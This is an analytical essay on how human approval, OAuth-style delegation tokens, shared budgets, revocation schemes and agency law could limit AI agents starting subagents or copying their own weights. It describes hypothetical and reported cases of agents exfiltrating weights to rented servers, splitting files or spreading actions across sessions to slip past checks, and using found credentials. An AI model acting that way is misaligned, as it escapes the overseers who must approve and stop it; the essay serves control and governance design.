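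Supporters of the rule can reply that even careless approval slows a chain down and gives H a chance to stop it. The financial services paper suggests that firms check whether approvers are paying attention by recording how long they take and how often they refuse, and by inserting bad requests that the system will block even if approved. Better prompts might help too. Instead of a line of code, H could see a sentence explaining that a second copy of the model will run on a machine the developer doesn't control.

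These replies don't justify applying the rule to 1,110 ordinary subagents, because H would still have to make hundreds of similar decisions. They work better for copying weights, which should be rare enough for H to examine each request as a plan. But rarity alone won't be enough, because Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

### One sentence that permits everything

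Critics can argue that the root rule leaves almost nothing for a ban to prohibit once H has written "start as many agents as you need". Even the 13,000 copies in Palisade's simulation would count as approved. Tracing a copy back to H doesn't prove that H wanted it. The July attack on Hugging Face shows that people can approve the start of every agent and still be surprised by what the agents do together.

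A defender can answer that the root approval covers only what H authorized, so B's copy on a rented server falls outside it, however clearly the records connect B to H. This improves on the crudest version of the rule, but someone must still decide whether each copy is within H's approval. If nobody asks H, an AI system makes that decision, and the classifier's errors about scope suggest that AI systems are poorly suited to making it.

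H could reduce the guesswork by being specific. In Claude Code, a user who wants to lift one of the classifier's blocks generally has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the permission normally covers one action. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't permit an agent to overwrite the history of a particular branch. A root approval that followed this standard wouldn't make the ban meaningless, but it would cover few copies that H hadn't foreseen. Technical limits on number, time and place could make a broader approval safer.

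### Many small steps

Agents can get around an important-steps rule by reaching a forbidden result through steps that aren't on the list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that an action "can be permitted in isolation" and still complete something the user forbade. B might split the weights into 500 pieces and send each one as test data. A might start a thousand weak agents instead of one strong one. If each new system were only 5% more capable than its parent, assuming that could be measured, the fifteenth would be more than twice as capable as A.

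An agent could do all of this without intending to evade the rule. Developers want agents to look for another route after a refusal, and Codex finds an acceptable one more than half the time in OpenAI's internal use. If B is refused permission to send its own weights, it might download a public copy of the same model, as a few of Palisade's agents did.

A rule can close some of these gaps by specifying results. It could require a person's approval before a working copy exists outside the developer's servers, however the pieces got there. It could require that each new system be compared with A rather than with its immediate parent. It could also require a new human decision once the chain reaches a certain number of agents, which would cover the case of the thousand weak agents.

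Applying such a rule means looking at many actions together. Claude Code's classifier does this on a small scale by treating a string of joined commands as one action and examining a script's contents before the agent runs it. Linking actions is much harder when they belong to different sessions. In its February research, Anthropic said it had to study the actions of business customers' agents one at a time because it could not reliably link separate requests into sessions. A developer in that position might see B's 500 uploads as 500 unrelated events, unless the chain carried a record of what its agents had already done.

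## How can one approval be limited as it passes down a chain?

After H approves A's task, other computers need a way to check what A may do. Software usually handles this with a *token*, a piece of data that a service accepts as proof of permission, as a theatre accepts a ticket. The issuer can write limits into the token, and they hold as long as every service that accepts the token checks them.

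In OAuth, a widely used standard for permissions of this kind, H gives approval to an *authorization server*, which issues a token to A, so H never has to give A a password. A shows the token to a *resource server*, such as the company's file store, which does only what the token allows. The token lists *scopes*, such as reading documents, and usually has an expiry time.

This basic arrangement doesn't provide for B. A could give B its own token, but then B would have all of A's access, and the file store couldn't distinguish the two agents. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) describes an alternative in which A sends its token to the authorization server and asks for a new one for B. In a delegation, the new token still names H as the person whose authority is being used, and an "act" entry names B as the agent now acting. If B later obtains a token for a subagent C, the server can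 nest B's entry inside C's, so that C's token names both agents.

The "act" entries identify agents but omit the restrictions at each handover, as Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*. They add that the authorization server writes the entries alone, without proof that A agreed to pass anything on. According to Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the earlier names are only informational, and the standard doesn't define how to preserve or validate the path. A company could follow the standard exactly and still be unable to prove that B received less authority than A had.

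### A signed record of each handover

Liu and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, would add a record to the token for each handover between agents. The authorization server signs each record, which identifies the delegating agent, the receiving agent and the time. The record can also include the scope, a more detailed policy, a reference to the human's original approval and the delegating agent's signature. With both signatures, neither the server nor the delegating agent could invent a handover alone, and the delegating agent couldn't later deny one.

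When A asks for a token for B, the server checks that A's own token is valid and permits delegation, that B is the agent it claims to be, and that B's scope is equal to or narrower than A's. The file store then checks the signatures, confirms that the agent receiving authority in one record is the agent delegating in the next, and rejects the token if the scope grew at any step.

The draft also recommends that the server go back to the user when the user has never approved the receiving agent, when the operation is high-risk, and usually when authority passes to another organisation's systems. The server may skip the question if the user's standing authorization already covers the case. This is close to an important-steps rule. H would hear about B's plan to copy its weights if the operator had classed that as high-risk.

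For ordinary subagents, the result depends on what counts as a new agent. The 700th instance of a model might be an agent that H has never approved, or the same agent H approved at the start. The draft doesn't define this, so the server could ask H 1,110 questions or only one. If H had written "start as many agents as you need", the server could treat that as a standing authorization and ask nothing.

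Two of the draft's examples show how hard it is to keep a permission from growing. In the first, one agent allows a second to perform only shopping-cart operations, but the second allows a third to check an item's stock, which the second agent's own policy doesn't permit. This is presumably a slip in an early draft, and a later example gives the second agent both permissions. But comparing detailed policies automatically can be intractable, according to the draft, which lets the resource server rely on the authorization server's signature instead.

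In the later example, the user confirmed "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart", and the assistant delegated inventory operations. A note in the token records the difference. Every later handover is correctly signed and narrowed, but the approval it narrows had already been interpreted too broadly. Claude Code's classifier similarly erred by interpreting users' statements too broadly.

### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

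In token exchange, A has to contact the authorization server each time it delegates. *Macaroons*, a token design from 2014, let A narrow a token without contacting the server. They use a keyed hash, a function that turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can work out the key from the code.

The issuer starts with a secret key *k* and computes a first code from the token's name:

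*s*₀ = hash(*k*, name)

The issuer gives A the name and *s*₀. To restrict the token before passing it to B, A writes a restriction *c*₁, such as "read only", and uses *s*₀ as the key for the next code:

*s*₁ = hash(*s*₀, *c*₁)

B receives the name, the restriction and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. When B presents the token, the issuer starts from *k*, recomputes both codes and accepts the token only if the result matches *s*₁ and B's request obeys *c*₁. B can add a second restriction in the same way before passing the token to C. B can't remove the first restriction, because that would require *s*₀, which B can't calculate from *s*₁.

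*Attenuation* is the rule that an agent may pass on no more authority than it holds. To enforce it, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes building agents' tokens on macaroons or on a newer design called Biscuits. For example, a token could give read-only access to one project's folder on a file server.

Attenuation depends on A choosing to narrow the token, because A still has the wider version and could send B that instead. Even if A can pass on "no more" authority than it has, it can still give B all of it.

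Tomašev and colleagues suggest adding *meta-permissions*, which govern the permissions an agent may grant to others. This matches the distinction between permission to make a copy and the power to approve copies. For example, H could let A start subagents without letting it pass that permission on, so A's ten subagents couldn't start any of their own. Liu and colleagues similarly let a server mark some scopes as ones an agent can't delegate.

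### The principal chain in *Bounded Agents*

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) models attenuation mathematically and adds budgets to it. The model starts from a *principal chain*, written *C* = ⟨*p*₀, *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ⟩, where *p*₀ is the human and each later *p*ᵢ is an agent that received its authority from the one before. In the running example, H is *p*₀, orchestrator A is *p*₁ and subagent B is *p*₂.

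Each member of the chain has a scope *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*):

- *R* is the set of resources it may use.
- *A* is the set of action types it may perform, such as reading or sending. (This *A* has nothing to do with the orchestrator.)
- *D* is the set of data classifications it may handle.
- *X* is the set of forbidden pairs of action types, which may not both occur in one session.

When a member delegates, software outside the model combines its scope with the scope that the recipient's role calls for:

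*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

Each agent's scope combines the scope of the agent above it with the scope of its own role, written *S*(*p*ᵢ) = *S*(*p*ᵢ₋₁) ⊓ *S*ᵣₒₗₑ(*p*ᵢ). The operator ⊓ keeps only the permissions that appear in both scopes (∩) and every prohibition that appears in either (∪). If the orchestrator may read and edit code, and a tester's role allows reading code and sending email, a subagent in that role may only read code. Each step down the chain can therefore remove permissions or add prohibitions, but never the reverse.

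Forbidden pairs can restrict the copying of weights. H's company might let agents either read model files or send data to outside machines, but not both in one session. B then couldn't read its weights and send them to a rented server in the same session.

The chain also carries a *delegation budget*, *B* = (δₘₐₓ, βₘₐₓ, ρₘₐₓ, σₘₐₓ, κ, costₘₐₓ). Here too, *B* does not refer to the agent. Each part of the budget is a limit that can decrease along the chain but never increase.

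| Symbol | What it limits | What it could mean for H's chain |
|---|---|---|
| δₘₐₓ | Delegation depth | No agent more than three handovers below A |
| βₘₐₓ | Cumulative "blast radius", the potential damage from the resources used | Little access to important systems |
| ρₘₐₓ | Irreversible effects | At most two permanent deletions |
| σₘₐₓ | The sensitivity class of the data | Nothing above "confidential" |
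| κ | Combining actions across separate domains | No mixing of code work and payments |
| costₘₐₓ | Computing cost | At most $50 |

The operator gives each resource *r* a blast-radius score, blast(*r*), between 0 and 1. An agent can use *r* only if *r* is in its scope and blast(*r*) is no larger than the agent's ceiling, βₘₐₓ, minus whatever the chain has already used. Muruaga suggests reducing βₘₐₓ to 70% of its value at each handover. If H's ceiling were 1.0 and the chain had used nothing, the ceilings would be 0.7 for the orchestrator, 0.49 for the subagent and 0.343 for the agent below that. The paper's illustrative scores are 0.88 for a production database, 0.40 for a shared team document and 0.14 for a calendar entry. With those scores, the orchestrator couldn't use the database, the subagent could still open the document, and the next agent could open only the calendar entry.

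### What the model guarantees, and the tests

The first of two results Muruaga proves is that the set of resources within an agent's reach, BRₘₐₓ(*p*ᵢ), always lies inside the set within reach of the agent before it. This is because, at each handover, the scope cannot widen, the ceiling cannot rise, and the amount already used cannot fall. An attacker who takes over B therefore gets no more than B's position allows.

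The second result is that if a forbidden outcome requires some pair of actions and *X* contains that pair, no sequence of permitted actions can produce the outcome. This is because an agent would have to complete the pair, and the software would refuse whichever action came second. The software can also forbid ordered lists of three or more actions.

The tests cover 3,154 cases, some of which overlap. In 99 simulated chains of two to eight handovers, the software gave the expected answer every time, permitting 23 and refusing 76. To test it against an agent that an attacker fully controls, Muruaga inserted a harmful action directly after the agent's first legitimate one. Attempts to steal data succeeded in 75 to 100% of cases without protection, depending on the domain, and in none with it. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation,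 such as creating false calendar entries.

Sending weights to an outside server is a form of data theft, so the first of these results is the most relevant to B. That result depends heavily on the list of forbidden pairs. In a separate benchmark, removing one pair from the list let 39.9% of the data thefts through. Attacks that needed only one permitted action also often worked, with 60.4% of the direct-harm cases in that benchmark succeeding. If B could upload a whole model with a single tool, there might be no pair to forbid.

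The protection also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed, by 13.9 percentage points under the strict settings and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a human who could approve the actions that needed approval.

The guarantees assume that nobody has compromised the checking software, that it considers actions one at a time even when several agents are working, and that all the relevant actions belong to one session. Muruaga designed the adaptive attacks himself, used only synthetic benchmarks and hasn't had a computer check the proofs. These are reasonable limits for a first paper. The larger problem for replication is that none of the six ceilings limits the number of agents.

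### Six types of delegation

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) start from the similar principle that an agent may use a resource only if a chain of delegation connects it to a user who may use that resource. In their model, users can delegate to agents and agents can delegate to other agents, but agents can't delegate back to users, so no agent can become the source of another's authority. They distinguish six types of delegation.

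| Type | What it limits | Does it cap the number of agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | No |
| Scoped, with attenuation | Actions or resources | Only if the scope excludes starting agents |
| Conditional | The circumstances, such as the region | Only if a condition refers to a count kept elsewhere |
| Depth-bounded | Onward handovers, up to *K* | Only if each agent also has a limit on how many it can start |
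| Temporal | The period of validity | Only if something also limits the speed of copying |
| Group | Delegation without enough approvers, such as two of three | No |

With *K* = 0, A can't delegate at all. With *K* = 1, A can start subagents, but they can't start others. With *K* = 3, the result is H's familiar tree.

The group type looks like the best protection for serious decisions such as copying weights, but how well it protects depends on who can be an approver. Ibrahim and Li require approval from several "principals", which can be users or agents. If two of the three approvers could be instances of A's model, AI systems could approve each other's requests. A replication rule that used the group type would have to require that the approvers be people.

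Ibrahim and Li also say that their system of rules has no general way to count. For group approval, they would use a trusted program outside the rules to confirm that enough principals had agreed. A cap on the number of agents would probably need a similar outside program.

### Narrower permissions, more agents

Suppose A's token includes permission to start agents. A can remove every other permission, such as file editing and email, from the tokens it gives its subagents, and the subagents can do the same for theirs. Attenuation works as intended, because no agent gets more permissions than the one that started it, but the number of agents still grows. Four cases show what does and doesn't stop this growth.

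If an approval lets each agent start ten more but doesn't limit the number of layers, the total number of agents has no maximum. If every agent starts ten, *d* layers contain 10 + 10² + … + 10ᵈ agents, so six layers contain 1,111,110. The growth stops only when money or computing power runs out.

If each agent can start ten others, to a depth of three, H's approval covers at most 1,110 agents. That total depends on both limits. If the depth limit stayed at three and each agent could start 100, the total would be 1,010,100. Liu and colleagues recommend a default maximum of five handovers, which at ten agents each would still allow 111,110. They chose five partly because each handover adds 500 to 1,000 bytes to the token, and many web servers reject oversized tokens.

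A *shared budget* is one total that every agent in a chain draws down. If H allows 50 new agents, each new agent uses up one of the 50, whichever agent starts it. A could start all 50 itself, or it could start ten, four of which start ten each. The agents could also form a single line 50 layers deep. The total never exceeds 50, so H doesn't have to predict how A will organise the work.

**A two-hour expiry** limits the number of agents only as well as H can predict how fast they will replicate. If the number doubles every ten minutes, two hours allows 12 doublings, and one agent becomes 2¹² = 4,096, including the first. A third hour would bring the total to 262,144. If the number doubled every five minutes instead, it would reach 16,777,216 in two hours.

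### One total or a new ceiling for each agent

The third case depends on the word "shared". If H's instruction reached each agent as "you may start up to 50 others", three layers would allow 50 + 2,500 + 125,000 = 127,550 agents without any of them breaking the rule. Copying the ceiling satisfies attenuation because each agent passes on a limit no higher than its own.

A similar mistake is possible with time limits. "Until five o'clock" gives the whole chain one deadline, but "for two hours" might give each agent two hours from its own start, so the chain could continue indefinitely. Short-lived tokens don't solve this on their own. Liu and colleagues recommend tokens that last five to 15 minutes, mainly so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. An agent with a longer job would need new tokens, and if the server issued them automatically, H's approval would last as long as the agents kept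 requesting them.

Muruaga's budget model requires each agent to inherit the amount its parent has already used. This works well for a single line of agents, but the model doesn't specify what happens when one parent has ten subagents at once. If they all draw on one account, a $50 ceiling on computing cost limits the whole tree to $50. If each starts with its own copy of what remains, A and its 1,110 descendants could spend up to $55,550 in total. The proof about reach holds either way, because ten subagents together still can't reach anything that A couldn't, though they could do ten times as much with what they reach.

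Someone has to keep count of a shared budget, because a token is data and A can give the same one to a thousand agents. With macaroons, the issuer may not learn that A has passed the token on. Token exchange fits better because the authorization server issues every new token and could subtract one from H's total each time. It would have to handle requests one at a time, or two agents asking at once might both receive the fiftieth place.

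H could also divide the budget. A might start ten subagents and give each an allowance of four, for a total of 10 + 40 = 50. This keeps each branch from using up another's share, though any unused allowance is wasted. A server would still have to stop agents from using the same allowance twice.

A budget of 50 agents doesn't control what the 50 do, and one agent that runs for a week can matter more than 50 that run for a minute. A shared limit on computing cost would account for both the number of agents and how long they run, but H may find it harder to estimate in advance. It would be sensible to use both limits, together with a depth limit so that H can follow who asked whom for what. These limits reduce how much can go wrong when an AI system misjudges what H wanted, but they don't show that H wanted any particular copy.

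### Taking on liability or asking again

Tomašev and colleagues propose *liability firebreaks*, points along a delegation chain that a contract fixes in advance. An agent that reaches one must either take on full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human for a new transfer of authority.

The proposal addresses a problem with long chains, where nobody can reasonably expect the user to audit an agent many steps away, and each agent can blame the next. Tomašev and colleagues say that liability normally passes along a series of contracts, so the user claims against A, and A then claims against B. At a firebreak, the liability stops with one agent, which can't pass the loss on.

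An AI system could hardly promise in its own right to cover losses from the agents below it, because it isn't a legal person and owns nothing. If A made that promise, any money would have to come from H's account, so H's own tool would be insuring H with H's money. If A could choose freely between promising and stopping, it would have every reason to promise, since it would lose nothing by doing so and stopping would delay the task.

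A supporter could answer that the agent doesn't need legal status if it has put down a deposit. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents bidding for work lock up a sum that they lose if they fail. This could work well when the parties are really companies. If A hired an agent from another firm, that firm could accept liability for everything its agent started and deposit enough money to make the promise credible. But the firm, rather than the agent, would then be liable. The deposits would also have to be large. One illustrative bid in the paper offers a deposit of 50 cents on a five-dollar job, which would do little for anyone harmed by an escaped copy.

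Accepting liability for a copy isn't the same as approving the replication, even if the money to cover that liability is set aside. A rule that requires human approval for replication would have to remove the option of accepting liability and keep only *fresh approval*, meaning a new human decision before the chain may go on.

Fresh approval works well with a shared budget. The chain can start 50 agents, and then none of them can start another until H reviews the work and approves more. Agents already running could finish their jobs. A tree of 1,110 agents would need 22 further decisions from H, far fewer than one for each agent or even each batch of ten.

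Copying weights needs its own firebreak, however much of the budget remains. Tomašev and colleagues say that irreversible tasks call for stricter firebreaks. Muruaga describes a suitable mechanism, in which software scores each action for irreversibility, potential damage and data sensitivity. An action above a certain score needs an approval token that works only once and only for that exact action. If H approved one copy to the backup server and B then changed the address, the token would no longer match. The rule doesn't require a human approver, however, so H's company would have to set up the approval service to require one.

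### Standards, drafts and prototypes

Token exchange is the only one of these tools that is a finished internet standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets such standards, approved it in January 2020 after public review. The delegation-chain proposal is an Internet-Draft, which its authors can change or abandon at any time, and it expires on 8 December 2026 unless they renew it.

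Other proposals also compete with it. A June 2026 version of the draft by Prasad and colleagues includes six ways to record a chain, and *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for the "act" entry. If two companies adopted different drafts, a chain could lose its record when it passed from one company to the other.

The other proposals are further from everyday use. Muruaga has published working code and test data, but no results from a company using the system. Ibrahim and Li built theirs on OpenFGA, an open-source program for managing permissions, and measured its speed on large artificial examples. Macaroons are more than a decade old, but Tomašev and colleagues present their use for AI delegation as an example of what developers might build. They also note that MCP, a popular protocol for connecting agents to tools, has no built-in way to limit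 a tool to read-only access and doesn't support deep delegation chains.

Some cruder limits already work in practice. Claude Code limits depth by capping nesting at three layers, and the usage limit on the user's account is in effect a shared computing budget, though Anthropic doesn't present it as a control on replication.

### Copies that need no token

All these tools control access to services. That is enough to limit new instances on the developer's servers, where every request needs valid credentials. A server that counts tokens can stop a fifty-first instance from starting when only fifty were approved, and an expired token can stop instances that are already running.

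A copy of the weights on a rented machine can run without H's permission. If its token expires, the company's file store will reject its requests, but the copy can keep working on anything public. It may also find other credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. Any agents it starts on that machine don't count against the shared budget, because no authorization server records them. H's recorded total could still be 12 out of 50 while thousands of agents were running elsewhere.

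Limits on copying weights therefore have to take effect before the copy leaves. Muruaga's design could stop B then, because every action passes through a single gateway, which would block B from sending a model file it had just read. But the gateway keeps a record of only the current session. The software blocked 23 of the 24 attack variants that Muruaga aimed at forbidden outcomes, and the one it let through split the reading and the sending between two sessions. He lists this as a known limitation. Fixing it would require a record of an agent's work that carries over from one session to the next.

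## What follows if one link in the chain lacked approval?

Suppose orchestrator A agrees to let subagent B copy its own weights to the rented server, and B does so. The copy starts five subagents there. A week later, two of the five ask for access to a test database at H's company. M, a manager with the power to approve agents for the project, thinks they are part of H's software task and approves both. M doesn't know that they run on copied weights, or that only A agreed to the copying.

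A and B started under H's approval, so their existence is in order even if their conduct wasn't. The copy and its five subagents are harder to classify, and a regulator could choose among three rules:

- Under a *cut-off rule*, everything below the fault is unauthorized.
- Under an *own-approval rule*, each system stands or falls by the approval it received itself, whatever happened above it.
- Under a *surviving-path rule*, a system is authorized if at least one unbroken line of valid approvals reaches it.

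The table assumes that approval has to start with a human, and adds a helper that one of M's two agents starts later.

| System | Cut-off rule | Own-approval rule | Surviving-path rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy | Unauthorized | Unauthorized | Unauthorized |
| Three subagents M never saw | Unauthorized | Unauthorized | Unauthorized |
| Two subagents M approved | Unauthorized | Authorized, if M's approval is valid | Authorized, if M's approval is valid |
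| A helper started by one of those two | Unauthorized | Unauthorized | Authorized, if M's approval is valid and covers starting others |

The own-approval rule is the easiest to apply, because an inspector needs only one record for each system. But if that record must show a human's decision, the rule is the same as the every-step rule, and H's 1,110 ordinary subagents all fail it. If an AI parent's approval is enough, the copy can approve its own five subagents. An inspector who looked at one of them would find an approval on file and have no reason to check the systems above it, so the missing approval would go unnoticed after one generation.

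### The case for cutting off the whole branch

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, adopt the cut-off rule for agents that rewrite, replace or fork themselves. Each version of an agent has one parent, and a ledger outside the agents' control records what authority each version holds. When someone withdraws an ancestor's authority, every descendant that depends on that authority loses its own, including any that was offline at the time and starts up later.

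If an agent restores files identical to an approved earlier version, Zhu and Wang also treat the result as a new version that needs a new decision. On this view, the copy needs its own decision even though its weights match B's exactly.

A descendant can continue only through what the paper calls an "independent re-root", an explicit new grant from an outside authority that doesn't derive from the broken chain. Approvers that the copy controls don't count, so it can't start another agent and have that agent approve it. The paper's prototype gave the expected answer in all 32 test cases on each of two software designs. However, the prototype doesn't verify who is making a request, and the guarantees depend on every protected action passing through the checking software.

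The cut-off rule suits a ban because under it nobody gains from a breach. If M's approval could keep two of the five running, an agent that wanted its descendants to continue would have a reason to start many of them quickly and have them send plausible requests to busy people. However, the rule can also shut down agents that someone else has properly approved.

### VERA and agents with two approvers

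VERA is a proposal for avoiding that problem. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as preserving access to a shared agent as long as at least one independent line of authorization remains valid.

Suppose A and another engineer's orchestrator both delegate work to a security-review agent, R, which has its own helper. If H withdraws A's delegation to R, a cut-off rule stops R and its helper, even though the other engineer still needs both.

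Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, instead record delegations as a graph *G*, in which each agent is a point and each delegation is an arrow, or *edge*, from one agent to the next. The company responsible for the delegating agent signs the edge. Some points are *roots*, which everyone checking the graph has agreed in advance to trust. Write reach(*G*) for the set of agents that some root can reach by following the arrows. When someone withdraws an edge *e*, the agents that lose their authority are

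*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

where the backslash means "without". In words, the system finds every agent with authority before the withdrawal and removes those that still have it afterwards. What remains is exactly the set of agents whose every path from a root used *e*. R and its helper aren't in that set, because the other orchestrator's path still reaches them.

The software has to evaluate simultaneous withdrawals together. If H and the other engineer both withdraw from R, and the software evaluates each withdrawal separately, it finds a surviving path both times and stops no agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang simulated 39,991 batches of withdrawals and found that evaluating them separately left at least one agent wrongly active in about 21% of the batches.

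They also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a common framework for building agent systems, and 13 of them had an agent with more than one parent. In 320 tests, one approver withdrew approval from an agent that still had another approver. VERA kept the agent running in every test, while a rule that stops everything below the withdrawn link always stopped it. The workflows were their own test cases, so these figures are weak evidence of how often companies share agents in practice.

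VERA is stricter than it first appears when applied to B's copy. Where each agent has only one parent, it gives the same answer as the cut-off rule, so it stops the copy and the three subagents M never saw. VERA also builds its graph for a particular permission. In a graph for the power to approve copying weights, no arrow runs from H to A, and the approval A gave B does not trace back to any root.

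The two rules therefore give different results for M's two agents only if M's approval counts as a new path from a root. VERA's signatures can prove that M gave the approval, but the people running the system must decide beforehand whether M may be a root. They would also have to require roots to be human, since VERA requires only that they be trusted. VERA also doesn't handle policies that require several parties to agree, so a ban that required a human at every step would need a different formula.

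Even a valid path from M would settle only whether the two agents may work now. Unless a later approval can apply retroactively, they would still have come from a copy no human had approved.

### Approving a copy after it exists

The law of agency lets a principal accept an act that someone has already done without authority. This is called *ratification*, and it gives the act the same effect as if the principal had authorized it beforehand. Under the *Restatement*, the person who acted must have been the principal's agent or claimed to be. The principal must also know the material facts, or ratify despite being aware that it doesn't know them, and must do so before a change in circumstances makes ratification unfair to others.

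In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), the Ninth Circuit applied these conditions to a chain of companies. Three payday lenders bought customer leads from a firm called LeadPile, which got them from Click Media, which got them from publishers such as AC Referral. AC Referral sent Flemming Kristensen an unlawful advertising text, and he argued that all the companies above it had ratified the text by accepting the leads. The court disagreed. AC Referral had never heard of the lenders or LeadPile, so it couldn't have been acting for them. It was Click Media's agent, but Click Media didn't know that AC Referral was breaking the law.

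A principal who knows facts that would make a reasonable person investigate, but ratifies without investigating, takes the risk of what an investigation would have found. The court borrowed the *Restatement*'s example of someone who knows that a chandelier came out of an old building, accepts it without inspecting it, and then finds that it needs expensive rewiring. Click Media knew that AC Referral might advertise by text, but the judges thought text advertising too ordinary to raise suspicion.

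M's approval would not ratify B's copying, because M didn't know about it. The exception might apply if the request had shown that the two agents were running on an unfamiliar machine outside the company. But the exception decides who bears a loss, so it is a poor reason to treat M as having made an informed decision about replication. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, is stricter and requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with complete knowledge of the relevant events.

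M's approval also covered the wrong conduct. DeMott, who led the drafting of the *Restatement*, argues in *Ratification* that consent after the fact must specify the conduct it covers. She cites a 2008 Colorado case in which a lawyer settled a client's claim without permission and disappeared with the $25,000. The client recovered the same sum from a fund that protects clients, and the insurer argued that by taking that money he had ratified the settlement. The court held that this didn't clearly follow. Approving two agents' access to a database likewise doesn't clearly amount to approving the copy that started them.

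H could satisfy both conditions by learning the whole history and then expressly approving the copy. Under a ban, that approval might still not count. DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option, because the principal can wait to see how the act turns out before deciding. H could let agents copy themselves freely, ratify the copies that proved useful and reject the rest. By the time H decides, the copy may have made others.

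H would also be deciding under pressure. DeMott notes that principals sometimes ratify because refusing would leave them worse off, and half the project may already depend on the copy. In some circumstances, a principal's silence or keeping the benefit even counts as ratification in law, but neither would satisfy a rule that requires "explicit" approval.

Refusing all later approval would also force the company to delete a harmless, useful copy and make an identical one with proper approval. A better rule would let a human who knows the copy's history approve its operation from that day on, much like Zhu and Wang's re-root, while still treating the original copying as a breach. This would continue to deter unapproved copying and let the company keep the copy running.

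### What happens when H withdraws the root approval

Suppose H discovers all this at 3 p.m. and withdraws the approval that started the chain. In the law of human agents, withdrawal takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. According to the American Law Institute, an agent's apparent authority can last even after that, as long as an outsider reasonably believes the agent still has permission. Withdrawing permission from software involves similar delays.

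At 3 p.m., the authorization server stops issuing tokens under H's approval, so A can't get one for a new subagent. Tokens already issued may still work. A file store that checks the server's records at every request will refuse them immediately, but one that reads only the token will accept it until it expires. Liu, Yu and Jiang estimate the number of actions taken after permission is withdrawn as the rate of action multiplied by the sum of the token's lifetime and the delay in delivering notice of the withdrawal. If tokens last 15 minutes, notice takes one minute to arrive and each of 1,110 agents acts once a minute, the agents can take 17,760 actions after H withdraws permission. Five-minute tokens would reduce that to 6,660.

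By 3.16 p.m., the tokens that came from H's approval have expired, unless a server has renewed them. But if A passed work to another company's agents, a withdrawal that covers only the records of H's company won't reach those agents. In the LangGraph tests, a rule confined to one company missed agents in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have crossed a company boundary.

R keeps running because the other engineer still wants it. M's two agents also keep running. Their access to the test database came from M, so H's withdrawal doesn't revoke it. If nobody tells M, these two agents, which descend from an unapproved copy, will keep valid credentials after H's own agents have lost theirs.

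An agent may also keep running after it loses its tokens, because losing them doesn't end its session. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can carry on after its parent changes plans, and that an approval can lapse while an action waits in a queue. H therefore has to end the sessions and cancel the queued work as separate steps.

Withdrawing tokens doesn't stop the copy on the rented server, because the copy never needed them to run. If B rented the server through H's account, H can ask the hosting company to shut down the machine and delete the file. If only B has the login, H should try to get it before closing B's session, because the login may be lost with the session's memory. Then H has to find out whether the copy made more copies. Zhu and Wang exclude this problem from their guarantees. The guarantees cover only actions that pass through their checking software, and they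 don't reverse physical effects that have already occurred.

### Who answers for the breach

An administrator who put the weights file where the agents could open it, or turned off permission prompts for the whole team, may have done more than H to make the copy possible, because that person chose which actions A and B could take. H is the more obvious person to blame, having started the chain without setting tighter limits, but H never received a request to copy anything and may not have known that the agents could open the weights file.

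The operator, meaning the company that runs the agents, employs both people, so it is normally liable for wrongs they commit at work. It also profits from the agents, can pay for damage and can change the settings, so it is the best candidate to answer to outsiders. Between the company and its staff, more responsibility should fall on whoever decided to allow access to the weights than on whoever started the task.

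The developer shares responsibility if the model tends to copy itself when that would speed up a job, and the developer knew this and didn't tell customers. H's company could hardly have discovered this tendency on its own. H's company has a weaker case if the developer warned customers and the company gave the agents access anyway.

*Kristensen* shows what can happen when nobody settles in advance who is responsible. Everyone above AC Referral in the chain escaped liability under the only theory that reached the appeal, and Kristensen hadn't sued AC Referral itself. A liability firebreak could assign responsibility by contract to some point in the chain, but a stranger harmed by B's copy isn't a party to that contract, so a replication rule would have to specify who is liable to the stranger.

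### The financial-supervision model

An article in the National Law Review proposes borrowing from financial regulation. According to the article, brokerage firms must name the individuals who supervise their representatives and their automated systems, and a firm can't escape liability for a faulty trading algorithm by blaming the software. Under the proposal, a company with a highly autonomous AI system would name a senior person to answer for the system's conduct. That person would need to understand the system well enough to know when to intervene, and have the authority to pause it.

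This model is based on *3110. Supervision*, a rule from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerage firms. Under the rule, the firm has final responsibility. It must designate a registered principal (a manager qualified for the role) for each type of business and assign every registered employee to a supervisor. It must also keep a record of supervisors' names and dates of service for at least three years. Supervisors generally may not supervise their own activities or depend on anyone they supervise for their pay.

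These duties attach to people, offices and lines of business. A trading program has a named supervisor only indirectly, through whoever supervises the business that uses it or the employee who runs it. The article's description is therefore looser than the rule's wording. To cover B's copy directly, a replication rule would have to attach the duty to the AI system itself.

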